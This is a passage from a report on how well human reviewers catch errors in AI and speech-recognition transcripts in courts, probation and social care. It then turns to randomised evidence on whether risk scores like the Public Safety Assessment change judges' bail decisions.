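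Courts have adopted a firmer version of this finding. *Team Interpreting BenchCard*, a guide for Illinois judges, warns that accuracy drops significantly after 30 minutes and that interpreters often don't realise how quickly their errors are increasing. *Team Interpreting is a Matter of Due Process*, from the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators (NAJIT), is less definite. It puts the onset of mental fatigue between 45 minutes and two hours, depending on the speakers, the subject and the acoustics. It also quotes a recommendation from the pilot study that nobody should interpret a single speech alone for more than about 40 minutes. The 30-minute limit is therefore best understood as a cautious convention.

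If interpreters do fail to notice their own decline, a court can't rely on tired reviewers to ask for breaks. Similarly, most of the programmers who missed silent defects were confident that their code was right.

Working remotely seems to make the decline faster. In a controlled experiment reported in Moser-Mercer's *Remote interpreting* (2005), remote interpreters tired more quickly than those in the conference room, and the quality of their work fell faster over a 30-minute turn. This is relevant to courts that have one person monitor several rooms from another building, although listening to check a recording is less demanding than interpreting.

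NAJIT (2026) now wants courts to provide a team of interpreters for any proceeding that may involve more than 30 minutes of continuous simultaneous interpreting or more than 60 minutes of consecutive interpreting. One member interprets while the other supports, and they swap roles, for example every 15 to 20 minutes. The supporting interpreter has to stay attentive throughout to help with terminology, monitor accuracy and signal when the other has missed something or may need to make a correction.

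The supporting interpreter is probably the closest equivalent to a live reviewer in today's courtrooms. She checks a colleague's interpretation while the witness is still talking. But she has no exhibits to mark, has studied the case materials with her partner, and gives up the role after about 15 minutes. Korpal describes a study by the International Association of Conference Interpreters in which interpreters were under less stress when helping a colleague than when interpreting. This suggests that checking is easier than interpreting, at least for people who can do both.

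NAJIT represents interpreters, who gain work from this policy, and its time limits are based partly on the pilot study with five participants. Courts have been slow to adopt the policy for spoken languages, although American Sign Language interpreters have worked in pairs for decades. When a court can't find a second interpreter, NAJIT recommends that staff warn the judge in advance that the interpreter will need frequent breaks. *Interpreter Fatigue*, a short guidance note, says that judges often pause a hearing to rest the court reporter but sometimes forget the interpreter. They could more easily forget a clerk correcting text on a screen, because the clerk works quietly.

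### What stenographers can do

A stenographer records a syllable or a whole word by pressing several keys at once on a machine with a small keyboard. Live captioners either use the same kind of machine or re-speak, which means repeating what they hear into speech-recognition software. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, describe these as the usual professional methods and note that re-speakers also correct the software's remaining errors.

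These workers listen and write at the same time for long stretches, so the two activities must be compatible. Their skill fits Schumacher's finding that some people can combine two well-practised tasks with almost no delay.

A stenographer's skill doesn't show that a clerk could correct testimony while listening to it. The stenographer has learned fixed keystrokes for the sounds and words she hears, but the clerk has to compare what he hears with another version. In Pashler's review, close comparisons were among the tasks that had to wait when people were busy with something else. Practice might make the comparison quicker, but we can't infer by how much from a stenographer's speed.

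Working stenographers are also a selected group, because trainees who never reach the required speed don't qualify. A court that gives the transcript to whichever clerk is on duty doesn't select for speed in this way.

Stenographers can also control the pace of a hearing. In The Marshall Project's *In Court, Where Are Siri and Alexa?*, the Utah lawyer Nate Alder says that the most accurate record comes from a court reporter who slows everyone down and makes people take turns. Some of the accuracy that courts attribute to a stenographer's typing therefore comes from her authority to interrupt, which the clerks in North Carolina's District Courts mostly lacked.

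### The Philadelphia court reporters

Even trained professionals can have trouble with a dialect they don't know well. In a 2019 study in the journal Language, Jones and colleagues examined how court reporters in Philadelphia transcribed African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules. According to The Marshall Project, the reporters could not accurately transcribe the speech of some African Americans and produced records that were "ungrammatical and nonsensical".

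Certification doesn't rule out such failures. A trainee could pass the Texas speed test and still misunderstand a witness whose grammar she seldom hears.

Speech-recognition software has had trouble with some of the same speakers. In a 2020 study that Law360 describes, Stanford researchers ran thousands of recordings through programs from Amazon, Google, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. The programs made 19 errors per 100 words for white speakers and 35 for Black speakers. Allison Koenecke, one of the researchers, said the software might mistranscribe double negatives, which are common in African American English. Speech recognition has since improved, so error rates are probably lower for both groups, but that alone wouldn't close the gap between them.

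A human reviewer could widen this gap. If she catches 60 per cent of the transcription errors for both groups, then at the 2020 error rates she leaves 7.6 errors per 100 words for white speakers and 14 for Black speakers. If she catches only 40 per cent of the errors for Black speakers because she doesn't know the dialect, she leaves 21, nearly three times as many as for white speakers. A court that measured only her overall detection rate would miss the difference.

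Complaints are a poor way to find such errors. Connecticut makes its transcripts from audio recordings, and in one year people challenged only 30 of the 17,000 transcripts they requested, according to The Marshall Project. Officials checked those 30 against the recordings and revised 13. The others may have been accurate, or they may have contained errors that went unreported because witnesses never read them or nobody compared them with the audio.

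### Correcting captions live

Kuhn and colleagues ran the experiment closest to live transcript review. They recruited 75 people, mostly computer science students, and had 60 of them correct captions in groups of three. The groups watched a ten-minute German science video while a machine transcript appeared word by word beside it. They fixed wrong words in a shared document and could not pause the video. A professional narrator spoke clearly at 135 words a minute over soft music.

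The transcript started with a word error rate of 9.3 per cent. Correction lowered it to an average of 6.2 per cent, with 5.2 for the best group and 7.4 for the worst. So a group of three people with no other work removed, on average, only a third of the errors.

The video contained 1,381 words, so the transcript had about 128 errors. An average group reduced them by about 43, or roughly four a minute, which is one every 43 seconds per person. If a correction took 6 seconds, as in the earlier calculation, each person could have made ten a minute. Participants must have either taken much longer than that or failed to notice many errors. Sixteen people mentioned conflicts over edits, and another 15 mentioned trouble following the video after making a correction.

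Kuhn and colleagues tried four ways to divide correction work among three people. In the first, all three corrected the whole text at once. In the second, they heard the audio with delays of 0, 10 and 20 seconds. In the third, they took turns with separate passages. In the fourth, two people took turns while the third proofread 10 seconds behind. The final error rates ranged from 5.8 to 6.5 per cent, and the differences were not significant. The proofreading arrangement did best, but with only five groups in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

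Correcting errors also made it harder for editors to follow the video. They rated their workload at 44 out of 100 on average, compared with 13 for a control group of 15 people who just watched. In a quiz afterwards, the editors answered 4 questions correctly, compared with 5.5 for the control group. Thirty-three editors said they couldn't follow the content at all, and several said they had been listening for errors instead of meaning.

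Kuhn and colleagues conclude that dedicated editors should correct captions so that other listeners don't miss the content. Missing content is a serious problem for a courtroom monitor, who has to follow the hearing to log it. This is a reason for courts to have a separate person correct the captions, even if the monitor could fix the errors fast enough.

The error rate may understate what the editors achieved. They also reduced punctuation and capitalisation errors, although the researchers had told them to ignore these, and earlier work suggests that people tend to fix the errors that most affect comprehension. The participants were beginners using an unfamiliar tool, so trained editors would probably do better. But a trial has several speakers who mumble and interrupt one another, and a clerk who works alone has no partners to catch what she misses. The reduction of about a third is consistent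 with other studies that Kuhn and colleagues cite, in which correction removed 30 to 50 per cent of errors.

### Editing or typing from scratch

Correcting a machine draft usually takes less time than typing a new transcript. Kuhn and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Gaur and colleagues in which correction was more efficient when the error rate was below 30 per cent. A simple model shows why there is a threshold. Suppose typing a word takes *t* seconds, checking a word against the recording takes *r* seconds and fixing an error takes *e* seconds. With a word error rate of *w*, editing is faster when

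*r* + *we* < *t*

or, put another way, when *w* is below (*t* − *r*) / *e*. For example, if typing a word takes 1.5 seconds, checking it takes 0.4 seconds and fixing an error takes 4 seconds, the threshold is 27.5 per cent. At an error rate of 5 per cent, editing takes 0.6 seconds a word, less than half the time that typing takes.

Better software can't reduce the time below *r*, because the editor still has to listen, unless she speeds up the recording or skips some of it.

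The model also assumes that the editor finds every error. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) cites work by Che and colleagues which suggests that correcting a machine draft gives a more accurate transcript than typing everything by hand. For the paper's own reference transcripts, two people independently corrected drafts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program. They also looked up names and technical terms, and watched for repetitions that Whisper had deleted. A transcript looks normal without a repetition, which in testimony may be a sign of hesitation.

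### Correcting doctors' dictation

Hospitals were correcting machine transcripts long before courts considered it. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 doctors at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Software drafted each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own transcript of the recording.

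| Version of the notes | Errors | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software draft | 8,161 | 7.4 | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 0.4 | 41 |
| After the doctor | 328 | 0.3 | 21 |

The transcriptionists' review reduced the number of errors by 94 per cent, whereas the live captioning groups reduced theirs by only a third. The transcriptionists were professionals, they could replay the audio, and each recording had one doctor speaking instead of a courtroom full of people. Because of these differences, the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from being able to pause.

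The doctors' review removed only 29 per cent of the remaining errors. The doctors had dictated the notes themselves and knew the patients, but they signed half of the notes more than 23 hours after the transcriptionist returned them, when they might no longer have remembered their exact words. Only about one word in 240 was still wrong when they reviewed the notes, so the prevalence effect may also have made the errors harder to catch. They did better with clinically significant errors, removing about half. They also removed more than half of the errors left in office notes, but less than a fifth of those in discharge summaries and operative notes.

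Transcriptionists and doctors both missed some omissions when they reviewed the notes. One doctor prescribed the opioid painkiller oxycodone every four hours as needed. The software left out the medical shorthand for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it, so the instruction to the patient's carers in the signed note was to give the drug every four hours. Omissions made up 35 per cent of the errors in the software drafts and 41 per cent in the signed notes.

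Even people whose only task was to look for errors missed many of them. In a sample of 33 notes, two annotators working independently marked 329 errors in total, but both marked only 171 of these. If the annotators were equally good and all errors were equally hard to find, each missed about 32 per cent of the errors, and both missed about 36 more that are not in the total. Zhou and colleagues report a lower miss rate of about 22 per cent for each annotator. Most of the errors that only one annotator marked were minor changes to ordinary words, and the annotators may have disagreed about whether some of these were errors.

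A later study of nurses' notes, *Evaluation and comparison of errors on nursing notes*, also found that editing greatly reduced the number of errors. After editing, 28 per cent of the reports dictated with online software still contained errors, compared with 42 per cent of the doctors' signed notes. These percentages depend partly on the length of the notes and on what the researchers counted, so they don't show that nurses were better editors.

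### When the transcript changes what people hear

Reading a transcript before replaying a recording can change what a listener hears, so replaying it may not settle a doubtful word. Harrington, in *The use of transcripts in the criminal courts*, written evidence to a House of Lords committee, explains that people understand speech by combining the sounds with what they expect. The less clear the sounds, the more they depend on expectation. Listeners who have read a transcript may therefore hear its words even when the speaker said something else, an effect psychologists call priming.

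Knowledge of a case can have the same effect. Harrington describes a recording in which police thought they heard people discussing weights of drugs. An independent expert transcript showed that the speakers were talking about how much they could lift in the gym.

Harrington's group at the University of York gave participants a machine transcript and asked them to find and correct its errors. The software had written "Yeah I know" where the speaker had said "But yeah, no". Only 40 per cent of participants corrected this error, which turned a denial into an acknowledgement.

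That figure is for a single phrase, which Harrington chose to illustrate the danger, so it isn't an average detection rate. It also doesn't prove that priming caused the misses, because some participants may have listened carelessly or misheard the phrase for other reasons. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many people write "But yeah, no" when they hear the recording without a transcript.

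Forensic transcribers nevertheless design their work to limit priming. An expert typically starts with no information about the case, writes several drafts and learns relevant details only later. Two or more experts usually take part. In some laboratories, one person checks another's draft, while in others, people write independent versions and compare them. Only writing independent versions fully prevents the first listener's mistakes from influencing the second.

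This protection takes a lot of time. A forensic practitioner whom Harrington quotes estimates that indistinct audio takes 60 to 100 times its length to transcribe, so one minute can take more than an hour. Most courtroom audio should be much clearer and take less time, but a reviewer who transcribes it without seeing the machine's draft still loses the time the draft was supposed to save.

Priming also makes errors harder to measure. Zhou's team made the reference transcripts for the dictation study by listening to the recordings repeatedly and at different speeds, but they also consulted the transcriptionists' versions. If those versions influenced what the team heard, the reference transcripts may contain some of the same mistakes, and the study would undercount the errors the transcriptionists left behind.

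According to Harrington, judges' expectations can also influence what they hear, so playing a disputed passage to a judge who has read the transcript may not resolve the dispute. A better recording helps, because expectations have less influence when speech is clear.

Live review may have an advantage over later review, in which people often read a line of the transcript before hearing it. The clerk hears the witness a second or two before the words appear on the screen and can form her own impression first. But she has this advantage only while she is listening. If she is looking for an exhibit when the witness says, "I did not see him near the house that night," and then reads "I did see him", she may have no memory of her own to compare with the text.

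## Reports from AI transcription in use

A court usually doesn't know which errors a transcript contains, unlike researchers who plant errors in an experiment. An error is found only if someone happens to notice it or has a reason to look for it. The public evidence therefore consists of a few legal decisions, some government announcements and interviews with staff.

### The Indiana transcripts

On 23 July 2026, the Indiana Court of Appeals decided *Williams v. State*, a drug-dealing case. The buyer had overdosed and died (404 Media, *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says*), and the sentence was 40 years (Simple Justice, *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?*, 2026). In a footnote, Judge Paul Felix complained about the trial transcript.

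The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Notes Apparent AI-Generated Errors in Court Reporter's Transcript* reproduces his list of errors. Typing errors changed the meaning of testimony, questions and objections. The transcript misnamed some witnesses and lawyers and attributed several statements to the wrong people. It attributed the State's closing argument and a motion, presumably also the State's, to the trial judge, and an objection, presumably from Williams, to the bailiff.

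Felix wrote that the errors "complicated but did not substantially impede" the court's review. He inferred from the types of error that someone might have used generative AI to help prepare the transcript, and he reminded people who use such tools to proofread the result.

Word error rate would not count some of these faults. The closing argument attributed to the judge would score zero errors if every word were transcribed correctly.

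The linguistics blog Language Log's *Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026) disputes the judge's reference to generative AI. It argues that the reporter almost certainly used speech-recognition software to make a draft and failed to correct it. Such software also has to work out who is speaking, a step called diarization, and errors in that step would explain the misattributed speeches. One reader replied that some speech-recognition programs now contain large language models, so the judge's label may not be far off.

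Both accounts are inferences from the errors, and a person who types from a recording can also misspell a name or confuse two voices. The decision doesn't establish what software the reporter used, how anyone checked the transcript, or what other work the checker had at the time, so *Williams* doesn't prove that a busy reviewer missed AI errors.

The case does show that obvious errors can get into a transcript that a court reporter has to certify as correct. A reader could have caught this one without the recording, because a judge would not deliver the prosecution's closing argument. Either nobody read that page carefully, or the reader concentrated on the words and skipped the speakers' names.

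Felix's word "presumably" suggests that the appeal judges worked out who was really speaking from the transcript itself. If so, they could notice only errors that looked wrong in the text. They would probably have missed a dropped "not" if the sentence still made sense, unless a lawyer raised it. Their conclusion that the errors did little harm applies only to the errors they noticed.

Felix also cited *Orr v. State*, a decision of 6 March 2026, as "identifying similar errors". The Indiana Supreme Court's *Indiana Appellate Transfer Action* (2026), which records that the justices declined to take up *Orr* in May, lists Felix as the author of that decision too. The two cases in five months may therefore reflect how closely one judge reads transcripts more than how many are faulty. As in *Williams*, nothing establishes how anyone checked the transcript or how busy that person was.

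### One wrong word in a police interview

A single error is easier to see in *U.S. v. Smith*, a case in the federal court for eastern Michigan, because the judge had the recording. According to *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel* (Patrice, 2026), the government gave the court an AI transcript of an interview with the defendant after his arrest. In the transcript, Smith says, "But I need to have an attorney here." Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and heard Smith ask, "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

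The software got one word of eight wrong, along with the punctuation. That would barely change the word error rate over a whole interview. But under the Supreme Court's decision in *Davis v. United States*, a suspect must ask for a lawyer unambiguously. The software's version sounds much more like a request than the correct one, and the authorities had continued the interview without giving Smith a lawyer.

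The government supplied the transcript only as an aid to following the recording, and no court reporter had verified it, so the error doesn't show that a reporter's review failed. The error worked against the government, which gave its lawyers a good reason to correct it, but it is unclear whether they had noticed it.

Berg caught the error in nearly ideal conditions for a reviewer. He knew which sentence mattered, could replay it and didn't have to follow a live hearing. Reading "But I need" first could have primed him to hear those words, but he found the recording clear. He might not have found the same error among thousands of words if nobody had been arguing about a lawyer.

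### Justice Transcribe in England and Wales

The British government uses one tool on a much larger scale. The Ministry of Justice developed Justice Transcribe, which turns recorded speech into transcripts, summaries and notes. Probation officers throughout England and Wales use it, some tribunals are testing it, and the Ministry is studying it for use in the Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases.

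The tribunal pilots include the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, which hears appeals against decisions such as refusals of asylum. The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* describes live transcription of evidence, arguments and oral decisions. It reports that judges take fewer notes by hand, prepare decisions faster and have more time to engage with the people in front of them. It describes the transcription as accurate but doesn't give an error rate, say how many hours were saved or explain how judges check the text.

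The Unit presents reduced note-taking as a benefit, and it probably does help judges pay attention during the hearing. But a judge's own notes are also an independent record. A judge who wrote "did not see him" can later catch an omission in the transcript without replaying the recording. Without notes, the judge has to rely on memory or go back to the recording, if the tribunal keeps it.

In April 2026, the Ministry of Justice announced a study of whether Justice Transcribe can meet the required accuracy standards for Crown Court transcripts and make them faster and cheaper (*AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*). Contractors currently produce the transcripts, and victims have paid hundreds or even thousands of pounds for one.

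New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026) reports that the solicitor Katie Wheatley expects the study to explore how to verify accuracy. Brett Dixon of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, wants courts to keep the audio so that people can check transcripts against it. The Ministry does not appear to have published any results by October 2026. When it does, the error rate after correction and the time each correction took will matter as much as the software's raw accuracy, because hours of checking may cancel out the savings from using AI for the draft.

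The most information comes from probation, where officers supervise offenders in the community and write notes on their meetings. In an early pilot, the Justice AI Unit reported a 75 per cent reduction in note-taking time and a staff rating of 4.5 out of 5. After the pilots, the Ministry gave the tool to all officers in February and March 2026.

Use then grew quickly. The first edition of the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) counted more than 150,000 summarised meetings between October 2025 and 12 February 2026. The Ministry had counted over 1.2 million by 29 July, and the Justice AI Unit's *AI Action Plan Explorer* reports over 1.5 million by 14 September, with more than 12,000 officers using the tool. These counts come from the product's own analytics, which don't record whether the summaries were right.

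The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, made the probation scheme a case study in October 2026. Its *Productivity improvement* is meant as a practical example for other public bodies that want to save staff time. According to the press release about the case study, *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities*, staff report spending less time on notes, writing better ones and engaging better with the people they supervise. The release also repeats an estimate by the Ministry and the prison and probation service that the tool will save about 450,000 hours a year, but it gives no accuracy figure and does not describe how officers check their notes.

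A saving of 450,000 hours a year across 12,000 officers is 37.5 hours each, or about 50 minutes per working week. Officers added roughly 1.05 million summaries in the 167 days between the February and July counts, a rate of about 2.3 million a year. At that rate, the saving is about 12 minutes per meeting.

Saving twelve minutes is valuable if that figure already accounts for checking, but otherwise a careful check could use up most of it. An officer who replayed a half-hour meeting at normal speed to verify a summary would lose time overall. The published figures don't show whether officers save time while checking properly or partly because they check quickly.

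The Justice AI Unit quotes an officer who had ten appointments in one day and, for the first time, finished all the notes before leaving at 8 pm. The Unit presents this as a success, and it was clearly a relief for the officer. But the officer may have had to check the last of ten AI notes at the end of a very long day, when it would be easy to confuse one conversation with another.

### How social workers check AI notes

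The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, asked staff how they check the output of AI transcription tools for its February 2026 report, *Scribe and prejudice?*. The researchers covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and carried out the interviews between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on adult social care. Most of the 39 interviews were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with managers and technical experts, according to *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, CELCIS's transcript of a webinar in which Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, presented the findings.

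The authorities left checking to the social worker who held the meeting. Some social workers told Bruff's team that they skimmed the document for about two minutes, looking for glaring errors, and then pasted it into the official system. Others went through it line by line and took so long that the tool saved them no time. Parker (2026), an associate director of the Institute, notes in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article about the study, that some spent hours on a check. She concludes that it's unclear how well this kind of review works.

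The errors could be serious. One AI record described a person as having suicidal thoughts, though nobody in the conversation had mentioned any. The social worker caught this before the record entered the system. Other records contained the wrong names, or covered the weather or a pet when the important matter was a child's distress at her parents' arguments. Parker points out that slight but persistent gender bias in summaries would be harder to spot than a false statement.

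None of the social workers reported errors getting into their own records, because they felt confident that they caught them. But some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. Both reports could be accurate, since people who volunteer for such an interview may be more careful than their colleagues. However, the programmers who missed silent defects were also confident, and a social worker who misses an error has no way of knowing it. The reports about colleagues are probably better evidence, though they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

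Differences in how people see the risk may explain some of the variation, since someone who has never seen a fabricated sentence has little reason to spend an hour looking for one. Rowley's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the report's finding that some social workers had seen errors that could lead directly to harm, while others were less aware of the dangers.

A second reader may not help much either. In the same webinar, Stephen Morgan, who directs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, described an extra check in which line managers make sure records are personal to the child or family and don't look as though AI wrote them. A manager who wasn't at the meeting can notice stock phrases but can't easily tell that a well-written sentence is false. If staff edit out phrases that sound like AI, a fabricated detail might become harder to spot.

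Social workers have an advantage over court clerks because they took part in the conversation and can check the transcript against their memory of what a parent said. But the doctors in the dictation study had spoken every word of their notes and still missed most of the remaining errors. Memory also helps less as hours pass and other meetings intervene.

The public seems to care a good deal about whether someone checks an AI tool's work. Jed Meers of the University of York told the webinar about an experiment in which English carers read one of three versions of a social care assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool summarised the conversation and a social worker checked the summary. The third used the tool but didn't mention a check, and carers rated it much lower on almost every measure, including fairness. Those who read that a social worker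 had checked the summary were broadly content. Meers's description doesn't suggest that they were told how thorough the check was, so even a quick skim might earn the same trust.

### Transcripts that failed without AI

Courts had bad transcripts long before they had AI. In *Williams*, Felix quoted a statement in a 2001 Indiana decision that trial records "are rarely if ever perfect". To judge whether AI has made transcripts worse, we have to compare it with the methods it replaces, which have had more damaging failures than the one in *Williams*.

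ABA Journal's *Court reporters are fighting back against generative AI* describes two cases in which the recording failed. In *Cleveland v. McGervey*, the trial court did not start its audio system until the prosecution had begun cross-examining. In a North Carolina case, faulty equipment lost crucial parts of the victim's testimony. Appeal courts ordered new trials in both cases. At the 2023 murder trial of the South Carolina lawyer Alex Murdaugh, the defence ordered a rough transcript from a digital recording of an earlier day and found it of little use, but the trial continued.

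Court reporters can also fail to deliver a transcript at all. The Indiana Lawyer's *IN Supreme Court finds court reporter in contempt for delays* covers the appeal of a man sentenced to life without parole. He appealed in January 2023, and in July the Indiana Supreme Court had to order the reporter to deliver the full transcript within three days. Indiana has a shortage of court reporters, and an AI draft might have reached him months earlier.

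Human reporters also make errors. Kristin Anderson, then president of the National Court Reporters Association, told the *ABA Journal* that reporters strive for 99 per cent accuracy. At 160 words a minute, that would still mean 96 errors an hour. The figure is a target rather than a measurement, and Jones and colleagues found that Philadelphia's court reporters fell well short of it with speakers of African American English.

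Courts easily notice a missing recording because part of the testimony isn't there, and a lawyer who finds the gap can ask for a new trial. When a speech-recognition program can't recognize a mumbled answer, it may print a plausible word instead of leaving a gap, and a lawyer reading the fluent sentence has no particular reason to doubt it. So although nobody had to repeat the trial in *Williams*, these cases don't show that AI transcripts are safer than recordings.

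### The missing denominator

To know how often reviewers fail, we need to know how many transcripts they checked, how many errors they caught before filing and how many errors nobody noticed. Neither the court cases nor the pilots give all three numbers. A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose that courts use AI to draft *N* transcripts and that a share *p* of the drafts contain one serious error each. Reviewers catch a share *d* of these errors, and someone later notices and reports a share *v* of those that remain. The number of public reports is then

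*R* = *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *v*

The number of errors reported after review does not show how many remain in the courts' files. Suppose that half of 2,000 drafts contain a serious error. If reviewers catch 99 per cent of the errors, ten remain, and if people later notice and report a fifth of those, there are two reports. If reviewers catch only 60 per cent, 400 errors remain, but there are still only two reports if people notice and report one in 200.

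People are likely to notice only a small share of transcript errors. Judges and lawyers read a transcript closely mainly when there is an appeal, and even then they tend to notice what looks odd on the page. In Connecticut, for example, challenges to transcripts were very rare. The share noticed can also change even if the transcripts don't. After the publicity about *Williams*, more judges may look for signs of AI, and reports could rise while accuracy stays the same or improves.

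Corrected errors leave even less of a record. If a reporter corrects 200 errors in an AI draft and files a clean transcript, the transcript doesn't show the corrections. Zhou and colleagues needed the uncorrected drafts to count the errors that medical transcriptionists had fixed, and a court that keeps only the final transcript can't make that count. Reported cases therefore omit both the errors reviewers caught, which makes reviewers look worse than they are, and the errors nobody noticed, which makes them look better. We don't know which effect is larger.

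The probation figures have the opposite gap, because the Ministry knows how many meetings the tool has summarised but has published no count of errors. As a hypothetical example, if one summary in 1,000 contained a false statement as serious as the one about suicidal thoughts, 1.5 million meetings would have produced 1,500 such summaries, and officers who caught 90 per cent of them would have left 150 on file. The real rates could be far lower or far higher, and the usage data would be the same either way.

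Bruff blames the way local authorities evaluate the tools. Authorities often buy them to cope with staff shortages, so they measure the time saved, and many can't afford to study the quality of the records as well. National bodies could do more. The National Center for State Courts has identified both benefits and risks of AI transcription, according to the Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (2026). The center could also help American courts collect comparable counts.

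A small audit can be useful. If an auditor compared 300 randomly chosen summaries with their recordings and found no serious error, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one summary in 100 contained one, provided the auditor hadn't missed any. Showing that the rate was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 summaries with no serious error, which is 0.2 per cent of the meetings that probation officers had summarised by mid-September.

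## Studies of judges who use decision tools

Many American courts give judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. These courts record both the recommendation that comes with the score and the judge's decision, so researchers can count how often the two differ. By contrast, courts rarely know how many errors their AI transcripts contain.

In *Man and Machine*, a review of this research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that most of the scores come from simple statistical formulas rather than machine learning. But the judge's task is much the same as with a more advanced system, because some of the recommendations are wrong and the judge has to work out which.

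### How a risk score reaches the judge

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge holds a hearing to decide whether the person can leave on a signature bond (a signed promise to return for trial) or must first deposit cash. By law, the judge must consider the risk that the person will not return, the risk of a new crime, and other factors such as community ties.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is used in this hearing. Staff in the clerk's office look up the arrestee's age and criminal record and calculate three scores. Two run from 1 to 6, for the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, and the third is a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores with other considerations, such as the type of charge,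 to produce a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. The judge gets a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them.

The judge also has a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes adds that the arrestee has a job or family nearby, and the prosecutor sometimes adds details about the arrest or the person's record.

Judges can accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, so overriding it takes no extra work, but knowing when to override it is hard. If the printout recommends cash bail and the lawyer says that the arrestee has worked in the county for ten years, the judge has to decide whether the job outweighs the score.

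Judges seem to simplify such decisions even without a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a two-factor rule best predicted the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. In a 1975 study, judges said they weighed many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A risk score may therefore replace another shortcut rather than a careful review of the whole file.

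### The Dane County trial

Imai's team ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score's effect on real judges' decisions. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge got the PSA printout only for even-numbered cases. Prosecutors could not see the next number, so they could not steer a case into either group.

The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. These interim results cover 1,891 arrestees from the first 12 months and count only each person's first hearing.

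Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations in both groups.

| | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) | Judge did not see it (943 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 716 (76%) | 659 (70%) |
| Signature bond where the PSA recommended cash | 162 (17%) | 195 (21%) |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 70 (7%) | 89 (9%) |

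The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 24 per cent of cases with a printout and in 30 per cent of cases without one, where the judge did not see the recommendation. The printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points. If it only ever moved the judge towards the recommendation, it changed about one decision in 18.

Without the second group, a court might have concluded that the judge followed the PSA three-quarters of the time, although most of that agreement would have happened anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make a similar mistake when they report that judges followed the PSA in 70 per cent of cases. That figure is the rate of agreement in cases where the judges never saw the PSA.

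The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) printout seems to have had a larger effect on which people had to pay cash bail than on how many did. The judge set cash bail in 25 per cent of cases without the PSA and 26 per cent with it. But among people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, the share who had to pay rose from 43 to 52 per cent.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved. A judge can give a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or demand cash from someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe the second mistake directly, because nobody knows what a person who had to pay cash would have done on a signature bond.

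Randomisation solves this problem because the two groups should contain the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is a mistake. So if the share of people who get a signature bond and behave is one percentage point higher with the printout, the share who get cash bail unnecessarily must be one point lower.

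Imai and colleagues' early counts illustrate this for new crimes. Without the printout, 494 of 943 people (52.4 per cent) got a signature bond and committed no recorded crime. With it, 503 of 948 (53.1 per cent) did, so unnecessary cash bail fell by about 0.7 points. The share who got a signature bond and then committed a crime also fell, from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent. These two kinds of mistake together fell by a little under 2 points, but a simple 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 points fewer to 5.5 points more.

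Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for the arrestees' characteristics. They found no statistically significant change in mistakes about missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. The judge was also no better at choosing which recommendations to reject. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the PSA helped, though it could have missed a small benefit.

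The judge did better than the PSA would have done alone. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that always following it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. They also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and it too did worse.

The same judge decided cases with and without the PSA printout, so what the judge learned from the printouts might have affected decisions in the cases without one, making the PSA's influence look smaller than it was. Imai and colleagues checked whether the printout in one case affected later cases and report evidence that it did not.

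The trial's larger limitation for this report is that it varied only the printout, not the number of hearings a judge had that day or their length, so it can't show whether judges rely on the score more when rushed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see substantial gaps in research on how responses to AI advice vary with the judge and the working environment.

### Discretion in Virginia

After Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes in 1994, it wanted to free prison beds by keeping the least risky quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. It began using a risk score for this statewide in July 2002.

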